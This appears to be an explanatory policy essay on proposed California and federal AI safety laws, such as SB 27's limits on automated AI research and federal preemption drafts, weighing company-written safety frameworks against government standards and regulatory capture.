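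A share is also hard to measure. When engineers use a company's chatbot to write research code, the company might count the computing power as research or as ordinary use of its product. The independent evaluators would need a common rule for such cases, because companies could otherwise make research look smaller by relabelling some of it as product use.

SB 27 would still take an important decision away from the companies. If Anthropic loosened its threshold for automated AI research again, the state's limits would not change.

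Two other bills concern the same risks. Mowshowitz describes SB 11 as an outright moratorium and believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

None of these bills is law. The session's main work begins on 4 January 2027, and legislators can amend the bills heavily before any vote, as they did with SB 53. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom also planned an order that would let agencies prepare for new AI rules before they pass.

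### Federal proposals

Congress could stop California from going further. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would create a federal framework for AI and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft and that it could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development.

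The preemption could suspend the duty to follow frameworks in California, New York and Illinois, since those states' laws are aimed at the developers of frontier models. Companies could still write frameworks, as they did before any law required it, but they would then be bound only by whatever Congress put in place of the state rules. If Congress copied SB 53, company-written frameworks would remain the basis of regulation, with one enforcer instead of three. If it passed only general principles, the frameworks could become voluntary again in the United States.

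A single national rule would spare companies duplicate reports and conflicting court rulings, and it would still cover a developer that left California. Newsom also wants a federal law, but as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), which would let states add stricter rules. Woodside thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty. If he is right, a three-year preemption with weak federal rules would block stricter state rules when they mattered most.

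Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

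Under this plan, companies would probably still write documents about their risks and safeguards, but they would no longer make the final decisions. Anthropic's own policy, by contrast, lets the company decide whether the conditions for delaying a model apply. The plan comes from an industry leader, but its waiting period resembles the power in SB 27, the most aggressive California bill, to delay the use of new models in AI research.

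In a white paper published in December, Microsoft called for government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, wrote that industry standards were "a good first step" but not enough on their own.

### The case against government standards

Regulators know less about frontier models than the people who build them, which is partly why Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 in their report for the Carnegie Endowment. They add that acting too early could entrench rules that do not work, while waiting could leave society exposed.

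In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball acknowledges that the public relies mainly on faith in the laboratories. He still opposes imposing safety standards "at this time" because he doubts that policymakers could design them well.

The companies' own difficulties support this view. Even with Anthropic's private data, METR could not rule out that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. If specialists inside a company cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold, a state agency would struggle to set a better one. A badly chosen test could also do harm, because companies would focus on passing it while a more dangerous ability went unmeasured.

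Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. Computing power was a reasonable sign of a model's abilities when legislators chose their thresholds, but better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power. A legislature may need a year to change its rules, while a company can revise its framework in a week.

### The case for taking the decision from companies

A company's expertise about its model does not entitle it to decide how much danger other people should accept. As Becerra put it, companies "do not get to grade their own safety". If a developer releases a model with a small chance of helping someone cause an epidemic, it earns revenue as long as nothing goes wrong, but other people would suffer most of the harm from an epidemic. Even a well-informed and honest company could therefore accept more risk than the public would.

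Competition makes this worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the press conference on SB 27 that basic safety practices exist but companies largely neglect them for fear of falling behind. Anthropic made a similar argument when it loosened its promise to pause. If companies hold back because competitors might not follow, a common legal standard solves a problem that no company's own framework can.

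Government standards need not be numbers written into a statute, so the argument that rules become outdated is weaker than it looks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposed that agencies run formal standard-setting processes and hold companies to the results. The agencies could start from best practices that companies had already promised to follow. ARI also criticised SB 53 for being hard to update. Company thresholds become outdated too, as their frequent revisions show. The difference is who approves the change, since an agency would at least have to justify a weaker standard to someone other than its own management.

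Both sides are partly right. Companies have no special claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question, but the state needs their help with the technical question of how to measure it. California could begin by setting standards for what it can already check, such as the isolation of test environments, protection of model weights, evaluators' access and incident reports. A numerical limit on catastrophic risk would have to wait for better measurements. Until then, embedded evaluators could help the state learn what threshold would be workable.

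How well California could do this depends on its staff. Under SB 27, the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the research budgets of some of the world's most valuable companies every three months. If the office could not recruit enough experts, it would probably leave its powers unused or rely on the companies' own analysis.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example when large companies support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's plan. The suspicion is reasonable because large developers can pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can, and standards based on "industry best practice" would largely reflect what those developers already do.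 Officials might also have to hire their experts from the companies they regulate.

Mowshowitz replies that the two California bills place meaningful restrictions only on frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This argument is convincing for AB 1's evaluators and emergency orders, which would apply to a small company only if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research. It is less convincing for a cap on the share of computing power used for research. A company with hundreds of millions of users runs much of its hardware for customers and might meet the cap easily, while a rival that did mostly research would have to cut back. An OpenAI employee known as Roon thought AB 1 seemed good but had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of such caps.

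Support from inside the companies does not show whether the rules would serve the companies' interests. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bills, but they were giving their own views, and employees who fear an accident may not share their employer's commercial interests. A better test is whether a rule restrains the companies that asked for it. A power to block Anthropic's next training run would pass that test if officials were independent enough to use it.

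Companies could influence a regulator that sets standards, but they already have that influence under the system government standards would replace, in which they write the standards themselves. The November report left it to the legislature to settle the details most likely to limit this influence, including who selects the evaluators and who pays them.
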